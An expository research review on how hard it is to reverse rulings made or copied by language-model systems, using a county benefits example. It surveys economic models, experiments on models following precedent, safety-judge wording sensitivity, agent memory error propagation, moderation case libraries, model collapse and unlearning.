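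Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine who should decide whether to release a system. They assume that a developer can undo a release in the second period, that a limited test may reveal harm, and that developers are more optimistic than the public. In this model, taxes on harm work badly because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. The best policy is for the regulator to require a limited test when uncertainty is high, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. They cite as a real example Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks.

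*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through use and over time, but assumes that nobody can ever scale the technology back. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, only that it cares less about harm, or more about gains, than society does. The paper proposes that the regulator cap how far the technology may spread by each date and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. No other policy guarantees society a better minimum outcome. A county could apply this by limiting how many offices may connect to a new rule each year.

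In all of these models, the cost of reversal doesn't rise as more systems come to depend on the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed probability of getting stuck. Gans treats adoption as either free to undo or permanent, Guerreiro and colleagues mostly assume it can be undone, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume it can't. The models are more useful for deciding how to launch a rule than what to do about one that is five years old.

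### Reasons to leave a ruling alone

The county's option to change the rule is a risk for anyone who plans around it. A claimant may sign a lease because the county does not count her loan as income, and the housing office may build software around the county's figure. The OECD notes that spending can be as irreversible as environmental damage, with fishing fleets as the usual example. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, finds that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, which makes stability and credibility important to a government that wants people to invest. In the ten-year example, the ability to reverse the rule for 20 adds 35.2. If the possibility of a change led claimants and other offices to abandon plans and take extra precautions that cost them more than 35.2, the county would do better to promise never to change the rule.

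Courts also value finality for its own sake. A second decision can be wrong too, so a system that reopened every doubtful case would never finish. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent that it usually matters more for a rule of law to be settled than for it to be settled right, provided a legislature can correct the mistake. A legislature is unlikely to correct a line of code that no legislator has heard of. The case for finality is also stronger for closed cases than for rules, because a court can abandon a bad rule for the future and leave old judgments standing. Britain does something similar when it limits back payments to benefit claimants.

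Changing a rule treats people unequally depending on when they apply. If the county stops counting loans in May, someone who applied in April loses money that an identical applicant keeps a month later. Keeping the rule would treat them alike, but both would lose money by mistake. Unequal treatment is a stronger objection to repeated changes, because a rule that changes every year creates a new dividing line each time, and claimants start timing their applications.

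The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that waiting often reduces the benefits of acting and can mean losing the opportunity altogether. If the county were 90% sure of its rule, an irreversible launch would be worth 78. Waiting one year for certainty would be worth 81, but waiting two years would be worth only 72. The loss from delay falls on the people who would have gained from a good rule, and they may be harder to identify than the victims of a bad one.

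Finally, if a ruling can be reopened, those who stand to gain will try to reopen it. A claimant who loses $200 a month rarely hires a lawyer, but an insurer with ten thousand similar claims can afford to challenge the same ruling every year. If each challenge has a 10% chance of overturning a correct ruling, the ruling has only a 35% chance of surviving ten of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a related problem, in which a firm knows the regulator may change its policy and so changes its own behaviour now to influence the next version. Their adaptive cap avoids this because the regulator never has a reason to abandon it.

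### Cheap reversal without frequent reversal

Most of these objections apply to frequent reversals. The value of 47.2 was calculated for a county that reverses at most once, and only if the rule is wrong. That value depends on the cost of a reversal, which the county can lower by keeping a list of dependent systems, a record of the facts that decided the question, and a working copy of the old procedure. It can still make reversals rare by requiring new evidence before reopening a question or by barring the same party from raising it twice. Scheduled reviews and expiry dates provide some evidence on the separate question of how often an office should re-examine a rule.

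The quality of the evidence also matters. Suppose errors in the county's review after one year lead it to withdraw one in five good rules and keep one in five bad ones. The expected value then drops from 47.2 to about 27, which is still more than twice the value of a rule the county can never withdraw.

Making rules easy to reverse doesn't fully solve the problem of reliance, because people may hesitate to plan around a rule that could change, even if it seldom does. Advance notice and a transition period help them, but both prolong the harm from a bad rule.

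A high reversal cost also discourages people from checking whether a rule is wrong. Fisher explains that information about the future has value only to someone who can still act on it. Once reversal costs more than 108, the county has no financial reason to check its rule.

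## Experiments in which language models are shown earlier decisions

In the urn model, how long an early ruling lasts depends on how much a program copies the decisions in its library. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this copying in language models that decide refund and insurance claims.

In each trial, a model received a written policy, one new request and three past cases, and had to approve or deny the request in a single step. Each past case had a sheet of facts and a line recording the decision. The researchers changed either the facts or the recorded decisions and kept the new request the same.

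The experiments used two sets of requests. The first contains 65 of 310 requests, those on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast Chinese model, gave mixed answers when it had no past cases. They fall under nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund terms and Apple's warranty. A researcher wrote six near-copies of each request by changing one to five details, so that three deserved approval and three deserved denial. The second set has 34 requests under the policies of six invented shops and insurers. DeepSeek drafted the near-copies for this set, and the team kept those on which the model then twice gave the intended decision.

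The team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. All three are small or fast models rather than their makers' strongest, and larger models may copy more or less than these do.

### The pull of a recorded decision

Changing only the three recorded decisions from denial to approval made every model approve more often. The table gives the rise in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

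| Model | Invented policies | Public policies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | 41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | 32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) | not tested |

In one of the 65 requests, a customer asks Steam, an online games shop, to refund a survival game nine days after buying it. An update has removed the online co-op mode that the shop page advertised. The policy guarantees a refund to anyone who asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours, but this customer has played for three. The request is borderline because staff can grant a refund at their discretion.

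The prompt gave DeepSeek the policy and three past cases with the same complaint. One customer wanted money back for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had a ban for cheating in that game, which also rules out a refund. The third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. Without any past cases, DeepSeek had approved the new request once in six tries. It refused all six times when the three cases were marked "deny". When the same cases were wrongly marked "approve", it approved the request all six times and cited "similar past cases" in one of its stated reasons.

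Past cases influenced the model about as strongly whether they appeared as a user's message, as one of the model's own earlier messages or as the result of a database search. When the researchers let DeepSeek reason at length before answering, the effect on the invented policies fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points. But longer reasoning also cut its approval rate when it saw no past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%, so the lower starting point may explain part of the fall.

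In the urn model, a 41.7-point effect corresponds to deciding about 58% of cases independently and copying the rest, if the pull toward approval grows in proportion to the share of approvals among the cases shown. Yao and colleagues measured this effect only with sets in which all three recorded decisions agreed, so the 58% is a rough estimate.

### The facts push the other way

When the researchers hid the recorded decisions and showed only the facts of past cases, the models were less likely to approve a new request if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. The gap was 26.2 percentage points for DeepSeek (12.8 to 40.0) and 21.0 for Luna (9.5 to 35.4).

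The next table gives DeepSeek's approval rate on the public policies for each combination of facts and recorded decisions. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the time.

| Recorded decision on all three past cases | Facts favour approval | Facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

If an office's records are all correct, past approvals come with facts that favour approval and past denials with facts that favour denial. DeepSeek's approval rate is then 44.1% after approvals and 28.7% after denials, a difference of about 15 points. If the records are all wrong, the rates are 73.6% and 5.6%, a difference of 68 points. Wrong records have more than four times the effect of correct ones because the facts and the recorded decision then both raise the approval rate or both lower it. After three correctly approved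 cases, the new request was 11 points less likely to be approved than with no past cases.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the push from the facts, but their experiments can't distinguish between them. Comparison may draw attention to what a request lacks, so that three hours of play looks long when three other customers stopped within two. Or strong cases may raise the standard, as when an interviewer marks down an ordinary candidate who follows an excellent one.

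Comparison lowered DeepSeek's approvals even on requests that people would approve, so it does more than expose real weaknesses. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone and settled on an answer for 39. The facts lowered DeepSeek's approvals by 24.6 points on the 19 requests these people would approve and by 23.3 points on the 20 they would deny. With so few requests, the true effects on the two groups could differ by 20 points or more, but the drop is clear on the requests people would approve. The judgments also show that people can sometimes agree on an answer to a request on which a model wavers.

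### How similar the past case has to be

A claims office will not always have three near-copies of a new request on file, so the researchers repeated the test with near-copies of a different doubtful request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions moved DeepSeek's approvals by 9.0 points (0.0 to 16.5), compared with 42.7 for near-copies of the request itself. The effect of the facts fell less, from 29.0 points to 22.3. If the county's program behaved like this, the ruling on Ana's loan would strongly affect decisions about other loans from relatives, but would have much less effect on decisions about, for example, a gift from a friend.

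The team used the same looser kind of past case to test 72 requests from outside the doubtful group. Changing the recorded decisions shifted the results for these requests by only 4.0 points (0.3 to 7.8), which narrowly missed the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance. The results didn't change for requests that DeepSeek always denied on its own.

A request can get a steady answer on its own and still depend on the past decisions in the library. Without past cases, Luna gave the same answer in all six tries on 45 of the 65 public-policy requests, so an office that looked for borderline cases by repeating each request would have treated all 45 as settled. Yet changing the recorded decisions on near-copies of those 45 requests moved Luna's approvals by 27.2 points (17.4 to 37.0). The team never showed DeepSeek near-copies of a request it found clear, so DeepSeek's results don't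 establish whether its clear cases are safe from this effect.

### When past decisions help

Chen and Zhang (2025) found in *Case Law Grounding* that showing a model past decisions improves its answers. They tested this on two tasks in which written rules leave a lot to judgement. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as a particular group of people would.

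The program finds the 15 most similar past cases and asks an older OpenAI language model, one case at a time, whether each is relevant to the new one. It then adopts the most common decision among the relevant cases. The researchers compared this with giving the same model the community's written rules. Using past decisions instead of rules raised accuracy by 32.9 percentage points for a gaming community, 23.9 for a community about COVID-19, and 23.6 and 20.8 for two groups of toxicity raters. In r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, the gain of 10.6 points was not statistically significant.

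Human volunteers who picked the relevant cases themselves gained 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four groups. The samples were small, and the human result for the COVID-19 community comes from a single batch of ten comments. The gain was due to having the past decisions determine the outcome, since volunteers who could read the past cases and then decide freely did no better in those four groups than volunteers who had only the rules.

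This is compatible with what Yao and colleagues found, because the two studies define success differently. Chen and Zhang count an answer as right if it matches what the moderators did or the group's average rating. The past decisions come from the same people, so they are reliable by definition, and a model that follows them will score well even where the moderators' habits have no basis in the written rules. That standard is sensible for a community's own norms but poor for a benefits office, where a claimant can be entitled to money regardless of what the office did last year.

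Yao and colleagues deliberately recorded wrong decisions and treated the written policy as the authority, so following the record did harm. Their data also show that it can help. On 24 invented requests that took one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly decided ones, and 81.2% with wrongly decided ones. The sample was too small to establish the difference between correct and wrong records. Wrong records do harm on close calls, but these results give no sign that they make a model worse at arithmetic.

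Taking the most common answer among 15 past decisions also protects against an occasional mistake, if different people made those decisions independently. It would not help the county, because its forty-one rulings on family loans all derive from Ana's.

### A first ruling can turn on wording

The program's first ruling on a case like Ana's can depend on something as minor as the order of paragraphs in the policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They studied "safety judges", language models that compare a record of what an AI agent did with a written policy and return a verdict of safe or unsafe. Developers use these verdicts to rank agents and decide which ones to release.

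The researchers kept each record fixed and rewrote the policy in three ways that should not change the verdict. They changed the sentence structure, swapped in synonyms of equal force, or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. Three people checked the rewrites and had to agree that each kept the policy's meaning on six points, such as its scope and default rule. Because a model may change its answer even when the wording stays the same, the researchers also ran the original policy three times and subtracted the share of verdicts that differed between those runs.

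Three of the four small models tested changed 3.5% to 7.6% of their verdicts beyond that baseline. For the fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, the excess was 1.1%, too small to distinguish from chance. Moving the exceptions had the largest single effect in two of the three affected models, and in DeepSeek-V3.2 it changed 9.1% of verdicts. In one case, where an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request, the judge returned "unsafe" every time under the original policy and "safe" when the exceptions came first, although no exception applied. The verdict stored in a case library would have depended on the policy's layout.

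Weng and colleagues found that switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the judges' verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. That is at least three times the effect of any rewrite that kept the policy's meaning, tested on the same model. Their figures therefore don't support their conclusion that the judges react with comparable strength to changes in meaning and to changes in wording. The judges do respond to the policy's meaning, but its wording also has a smaller, unintended effect.

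Between 18% and 43% of all the changed verdicts came from harmless rewrites of the policy on cases that human annotators had found clear. The moderation process that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe treats a case as borderline if paraphrases of the policy produce different verdicts, so it would send some clear cases to the policy writers along with the ambiguous ones. The 18% to 43% share might be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers chose equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, while only about 10% of the cases in the full collection are ambiguous.

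GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model tested, changed its verdicts no more often after harmless rewrites than when it was run again on the same text. It still changed some verdicts on clear cases, but that looks like ordinary variation between runs rather than sensitivity to wording. If other large models behave the same way, rulings that depend on accidents of wording may become rarer, though a ruling could still depend on which run the office happened to record.

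Neither study combines the two steps. Weng and colleagues did not store their verdicts as precedents, and Yao and colleagues did not reword their policies.

### People who decide one case after another

Human officials also respond to the previous case, though less strongly and not always in the same direction. US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and the judges generally hear them in order of filing, so one applicant's result should not predict the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined 150,357 decisions and found that judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum just after granting it than just after refusing it. The gap reached 3.3 points in some subsets of the decisions, and it was wider among judges who approve about half their cases and when consecutive cases were similar.

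Baseball umpires show the same pattern. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the call is least obvious. Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a streak is due to end. They can't rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker because the previous one was strong. A contrast effect would resemble the influence of the facts in the refund experiments.

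Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *Path dependency in jury decision making*, found the opposite pattern in more than 27,000 verdicts from 1751 to 1808 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. A single jury there heard dozens of trials in a row, and many of the people it convicted faced death or transportation to a penal colony. A guilty verdict raised the chance of a guilty verdict in the next trial by 6.7% to 14.1%, and the effect came mainly from similar cases heard close together. Bindler and Hjalmarsson think jurors were most likely trying to be consistent with themselves.

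These effects are much smaller than the 30 to 55 points in the refund experiments, but the comparison is loose because the asylum judges, umpires and jurors just had the last case in mind, while the language models were shown three near-copies under the heading "similar past cases". Experiments that give a judge a precedent are a fairer comparison.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal to decide and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant details about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, yet in their written reasons the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, repeated the exercise with 299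 judges from seven countries and found a precedent effect that was "barely detectable".

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an earlier experiment in which 31 judges decided a war crimes appeal. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students had responded as the model did. Rewording the instructions did not make the model behave more like the judges.

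The model was arguably fairer than the judges, because it ignored an irrelevant fact that swayed them. But a judge who gives little weight to a weak precedent also gives little weight to a mistaken one. A county that replaces its officials with a language model may get more consistent decisions but lose some of the independence that helped stop bad rulings from spreading.

### Re-deciding old cases before showing them

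An office could try to use past cases without repeating their mistakes. Before showing an old case to the program, the office could hide the stored decision and have a model decide the case again from its facts. Yao and colleagues tested this with a library of 468 cases under the invented policies, after deliberately reversing some of the decisions. A keyword search then found the three closest past cases for each of the 34 doubtful requests.

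The researchers either scattered the errors at random or placed them on the cases that the search ranked highest. The table shows how many percentage points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the errors when a quarter of the library was wrong, compared with its decisions when the library was correct.

| What DeepSeek received | Random errors | Errors in the top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases with stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
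| The same, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Past cases with stored decisions, majority of four tries | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts of the past cases only | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Past cases that a model had decided again (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

A program that sees no past cases still scores above zero, because it loses the influence of both the correct decisions and the wrong ones. Asking the same question four times and taking the majority answer had no effect, since all four attempts used the same bad records. Telling the model to check the old decisions as it worked barely helped when the errors were in the top-ranked cases. Having a model decide the old cases again without seeing the stored answers removed most of the shift.

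This analysis was not planned. The planned test also counted mistakes that the checking model introduced, and on that measure re-deciding reduced the shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal. The data are also consistent with no reduction. DeepSeek had an advantage as the checker because it had already confirmed the right answers to most of the library.

Re-deciding would do less for a library full of close calls. If the county's program would count Ana's loan as income in six tries out of ten, deciding her case again gives the old answer six times in ten. Re-deciding her case for each new claim doesn't find the correct answer, but it stops one chance result from governing all of them. It also requires the full facts, and the county's short summaries leave out Ana's promise to repay. Nor does re-deciding help when the stored decision was correct but leads to later errors. Tian,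 Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, found that a correct earlier approval made a later wrongful one more likely in 13 open-weight models.

The library in this experiment held unusually close matches for the doubtful requests. Of the 102 past cases that the search returned for them, 96 were near-copies of the request. The library also stayed the same throughout, since DeepSeek's new decisions were not added to it. No claimant appealed, and no official noticed a pattern and wrote it into a manual.

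## Experiments in which a system's own outputs are stored and reused

Yao and colleagues kept their library of past cases unchanged, so a wrong decision in it could affect new decisions, but those were not added to the library to influence later ones. Other researchers have let systems save their own outputs and read them back later. Such a system can store a decision in any of three places, and each requires a different method of deletion.

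- An agent's memory. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a database. Many agents save a record of each finished task and look up similar records before starting the next one. Deleting a record is easy, but it leaves in place whatever the agent wrote after reading it.
- A case library. Each entry has a label, so an office can reverse a ruling by correcting labels, provided it finds every entry that follows from that ruling. Image match banks, which platforms use to remove copies of a banned picture, work in a similar way.
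- Model weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, contrasts experience kept as text, which people can read and edit, with experience that developers train into the weights. Removing a ruling from weights means training the model again, in whole or in part.

### Which outputs an agent should save

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents long runs of tasks. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks in network traffic. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

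| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything clearly hurt the first two agents and made almost no difference to the third. With strict selection, the health-records agent did three times as well as when it saved everything, even though its memory was less than half the size.

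Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to *experience-following*: the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may save the result, which then misleads it on later tasks. To measure this *error propagation*, as they call it, in the driving agent, they ran each rule a second time with the same retrieved examples but with correct outputs in place of the agent's own. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on a model's judgement, but narrowed and eventually closed under strict selection.

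The strict rule is meant to represent a human reviewer, but the researchers simulated the reviewer with an answer key. The county has no answer key for Ana's loan, because its rules don't settle the question. It could ask a second model to judge each ruling, but the driving agent performed worse with that kind of selection than when nothing was added. It could also ask an official, though two officials might disagree.

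Deletion depends on the judge in the same way. One rule removed records that the agent had seldom retrieved over the previous few hundred tasks. This shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. In the county's case, the rule would save storage but leave the mistake in place, because a bad ruling on a common question is retrieved too often to be deleted.

Another rule removed a stored record once the agent had used it at least five times with poor average results. When results were scored against an answer key, accuracy rose by 3.8 points for health records, 0.9 for driving and 4.3 for network attacks. When a language model scored them, accuracy rose by 0.7 points for health records but fell by 3.0 for driving and 7.6 for network attacks. The model was a weak judge, and its scores probably caused some useful stored records to be removed along with the bad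 ones.

### Newer models

Xiong and colleagues confirmed the main pattern on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but only for the driving agent. Several 2026 studies test parts of this pattern on newer models, though none repeats the comparison of all four rules.

The experiment closest to this report's subject is in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, where Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged agents' memories to see what the agents relied on. When they emptied the records of past tasks or swapped in irrelevant ones, performance fell sharply on most tasks. When they did the same to short lessons drawn from those records, performance hardly changed. In a system that stored only lessons, removing them hurt performance, but replacing them with strings of symbols made little difference. The results were similar on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each tested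 in a different system.

Newer models still follow stored cases. If the same is true of rulings, Ana's case could influence a program more than the manual sentence someone derived from it. But a manual may carry more weight than a remembered lesson, because the program receives it as an instruction.

Agents can also write their own rules by turning past cases into general lessons and revising them as new cases arrive. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 nineteen visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

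To find out which part of the updating caused the damage, the researchers used a larger set of puzzles and restricted what the model could do.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
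| Kept the original cases and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones improved results by 20 points. Early lessons, right or wrong, shape later ones, much as a policy officer who writes new guidance by editing the old tends to keep its assumptions. More capable models had the same problem. When four of them managed their own memories, all improved at first and then declined. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 solved 68% of puzzles, compared with 78% without a memory. Claude Sonnet 5 had fallen from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it solved without a memory.

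Storing lessons can improve an agent's performance, though. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a memory system that IBM uses in its products. In a simulated set of everyday apps, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without memory and 89.3% with all 191 of its own lessons. A summary of twelve rules gave less than a third of that gain, because most of the benefit came from lessons that the agent had learned only once. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with about 29 selected lessons than with all 199.

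These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because IBM's system merges only lessons that amount to the same instruction and leaves the rest unchanged. It also built its memory from training tasks whose results an automatic checker had marked as passes or failures. The agent was then tested on other tasks, and its mistakes on those never entered the memory.

Even so, one widely shared lesson was wrong. The agent had learned from many episodes to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. It assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and missed the rest. Jayaram and colleagues had to correct the lesson by hand. Their system counts how many episodes support each lesson, and they concluded that this count measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct.

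### Why deleting a rule may not remove it

Suppose the county deletes the manual's sentence on family loans and then asks an agent to draft new guidance from last year's decisions. Staff made those decisions under the old sentence, so the agent may well write it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They break down the chance that it happens in one round of rule-writing into three parts:

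- q, the chance that the agent reads at least one record made under a flawed rule;
- α, the chance that it then writes a flawed rule;
- η, the chance that the system stores the new rule.

The overall chance is q × α × η. If q is 0.3, α is 0.5 and η is 0.8, it is 12%. If those chances stayed the same over ten independent rounds, there would be a 72% chance of a flawed rule returning at least once. The formula doesn't establish that the old rule caused the new one, and Wang and colleagues found only associations between earlier and later flawed rules. But lowering any of the three factors would lower the overall chance. The county could set q to zero by excluding every decision made under the old sentence, provided each record lists the guidance in force at the time.

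Such labels are easy to lose. An early version of IBM's system rebuilt each merged lesson from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any information about its origin not on the list. The engineers now run an automatic test to catch this.

Wang and colleagues also tried storing no rules at all. Their agent keeps records of past tasks, writes guidance for the current task when that seems useful, and discards it afterwards. Averaged over three models and three simulated environments, it succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only task records and 49.0% for agents that stored only rules. In a direct comparison, discarding the guidance instead of storing it gained 12 to 28 points with Llama-4-Scout but only 3 to 7 with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Discarded guidance can still influence later tasks, because it affects the task records that the agent keeps.

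Keeping the original evidence limits the harm from a bad record. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted false values in the memory of an agent that discussed images with a user, and 80% of them remained at the end of the conversation. The false values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. The county's short summaries would give a program no such evidence to check the word "income" against.

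Accurate records can also mislead. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without a memory but failed with one. A language model traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. That item was wrong in 20% of all the failures. In the rest of the 52%, the agent had applied a valid item where it didn't belong, misused it, or overlooked a better one.

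### A library that people correct

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, has built a moderation system that relies on stored decisions but lets people change them quickly. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on 50,000 public posts that might set men and women against each other. Twenty moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk. The case library holds 40,000 of these posts, which the system uses to decide new ones.

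1. A model called NoteCap summarises the post in a fixed format and keeps suspicious phrases word for word.
2. The system finds the 16 library cases whose summaries are most similar.
3. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its own label only if the new post meets that threshold. Cases with subtle warning signs have higher thresholds.
4. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case meets its threshold, a person decides.

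The researchers then simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, including one for posts that only teach people about the law. The exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 posts. The researchers updated the labels in the library but did not change the models. The table shows precision (the share of posts given a label for which that label was correct) and recall (the share of posts that should have received a label and did). Both are averages over the four risk levels.

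| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also reads past cases | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| A language model trained on the moderators' labels | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points on either measure, while the trained systems lost 11 to 14. This is good evidence that a system can adapt to a policy change through its library alone. It is weaker evidence that CaseLaw beats retraining, because Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the other systems after the change. Training them on the new labels might have restored their accuracy, though it would have taken more resources.

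The correction was also easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because moderators had already marked every post that qualified for an exemption. On a live platform, staff would search for affected cases by keyword and similarity, then check each one. Any case the search missed would still count in favor of the old policy, and the researchers don't report how many a search would miss. Editing the library also doesn't restore posts already removed under the old policy.

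Near-duplicate cases also weaken the system. When three quarters of the library belonged to groups of near-duplicates, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can multiply one labelling error and overwhelm a vote. For example, Ana's case and its forty copies could fill all sixteen places. F1 fell by a similar amount, to 69.3%, when the library was unbalanced, with eight times as many cases for the most common label as for the rarest.

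A library also has to grow to stay useful. With 1,000 cases, the F1 score was only 64.0%. Xiaohongshu adds the system's own decisions, but first holds them in a separate store, where moderators check a sample. A batch can enter the library if the moderators agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. This keeps the overall error rate low but can miss errors concentrated in one kind of case. If family loans made up 1% of a batch and were all labeled wrongly, while the other labels were correct, the moderators would still agree with about 99% of the sample. Checking the doubtful categories separately would catch these errors.

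CaseLaw gives the same post the same answer each time, so repeating a request can't reveal that a case is borderline, but the vote count could. A post on which the library's votes split nine to seven probably deserves a person's attention more than one on which all sixteen agree.

### Model-made labels as training data

Paying people to label old cases is expensive, so organisations often have a language model label them and then train a smaller, cheaper model on the labels. This can turn a slight preference into a fixed rule. Suppose a county has 1,000 old claims that involve loans from relatives, and the language model has a 60% chance of counting the loan as income in each one. It will label about 600 claims "income" and 400 "not income". If the smaller model can't tell the two groups apart, it learns that "income" is the more likely answer for all of them. If it also always gives its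 most likely answer, it will count the loan as income in all 1,000 claims.

The usual quality check, testing the new model on further labels from the old program, would not expose the problem because it measures only how often the two agree. The 40% disagreement might also look like random noise, even though it reflects a question that the rules leave open. The county could preserve the doubt by labelling each claim several times and recording how the labels split, or by sending the split cases to a person before training.

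The effect can build up if each model labels the data for its successor. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the rarer patterns first and eventually produce poor results, which is called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human data and adding the model-made data to it can prevent collapse. For the county, that would mean keeping the decisions officials made before the program was in use, which would help only if some of them concerned family loans.

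### Removing a ruling from weights

*Unlearning* means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The only sure method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, which can be very expensive for a large model.

In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version that requires less computation. A developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. Removing one case then requires retraining only one model. This works well for a single person's record but badly for a ruling that has been copied into many other cases. If the county used 20 models and divided Ana's case and its forty copies among them at random, the county would have to retrain about 18.

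Approximate methods adjust the finished model so that it stops giving the unwanted answers but keeps its other abilities. They are much cheaper, but the information may still be there. In tests published by Zhiwei Zhang and others in 2024, models treated this way still gave 21% of the knowledge that was supposed to have been removed. When the researchers stored the models' weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Newer methods may do better, but the result shows why developers should repeat the test after any change to a model, not only right after unlearning.

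The county needs its model to give a different answer for people like Ana, and further training on corrected cases is a more direct way to get that than making the model forget that she borrowed money. The county would still have to correct the old labels and test the model on loans described in unfamiliar words.

### Refusals that leave no outcome

Training a model on outcomes, such as whether borrowers repay, avoids copying past decisions, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017.

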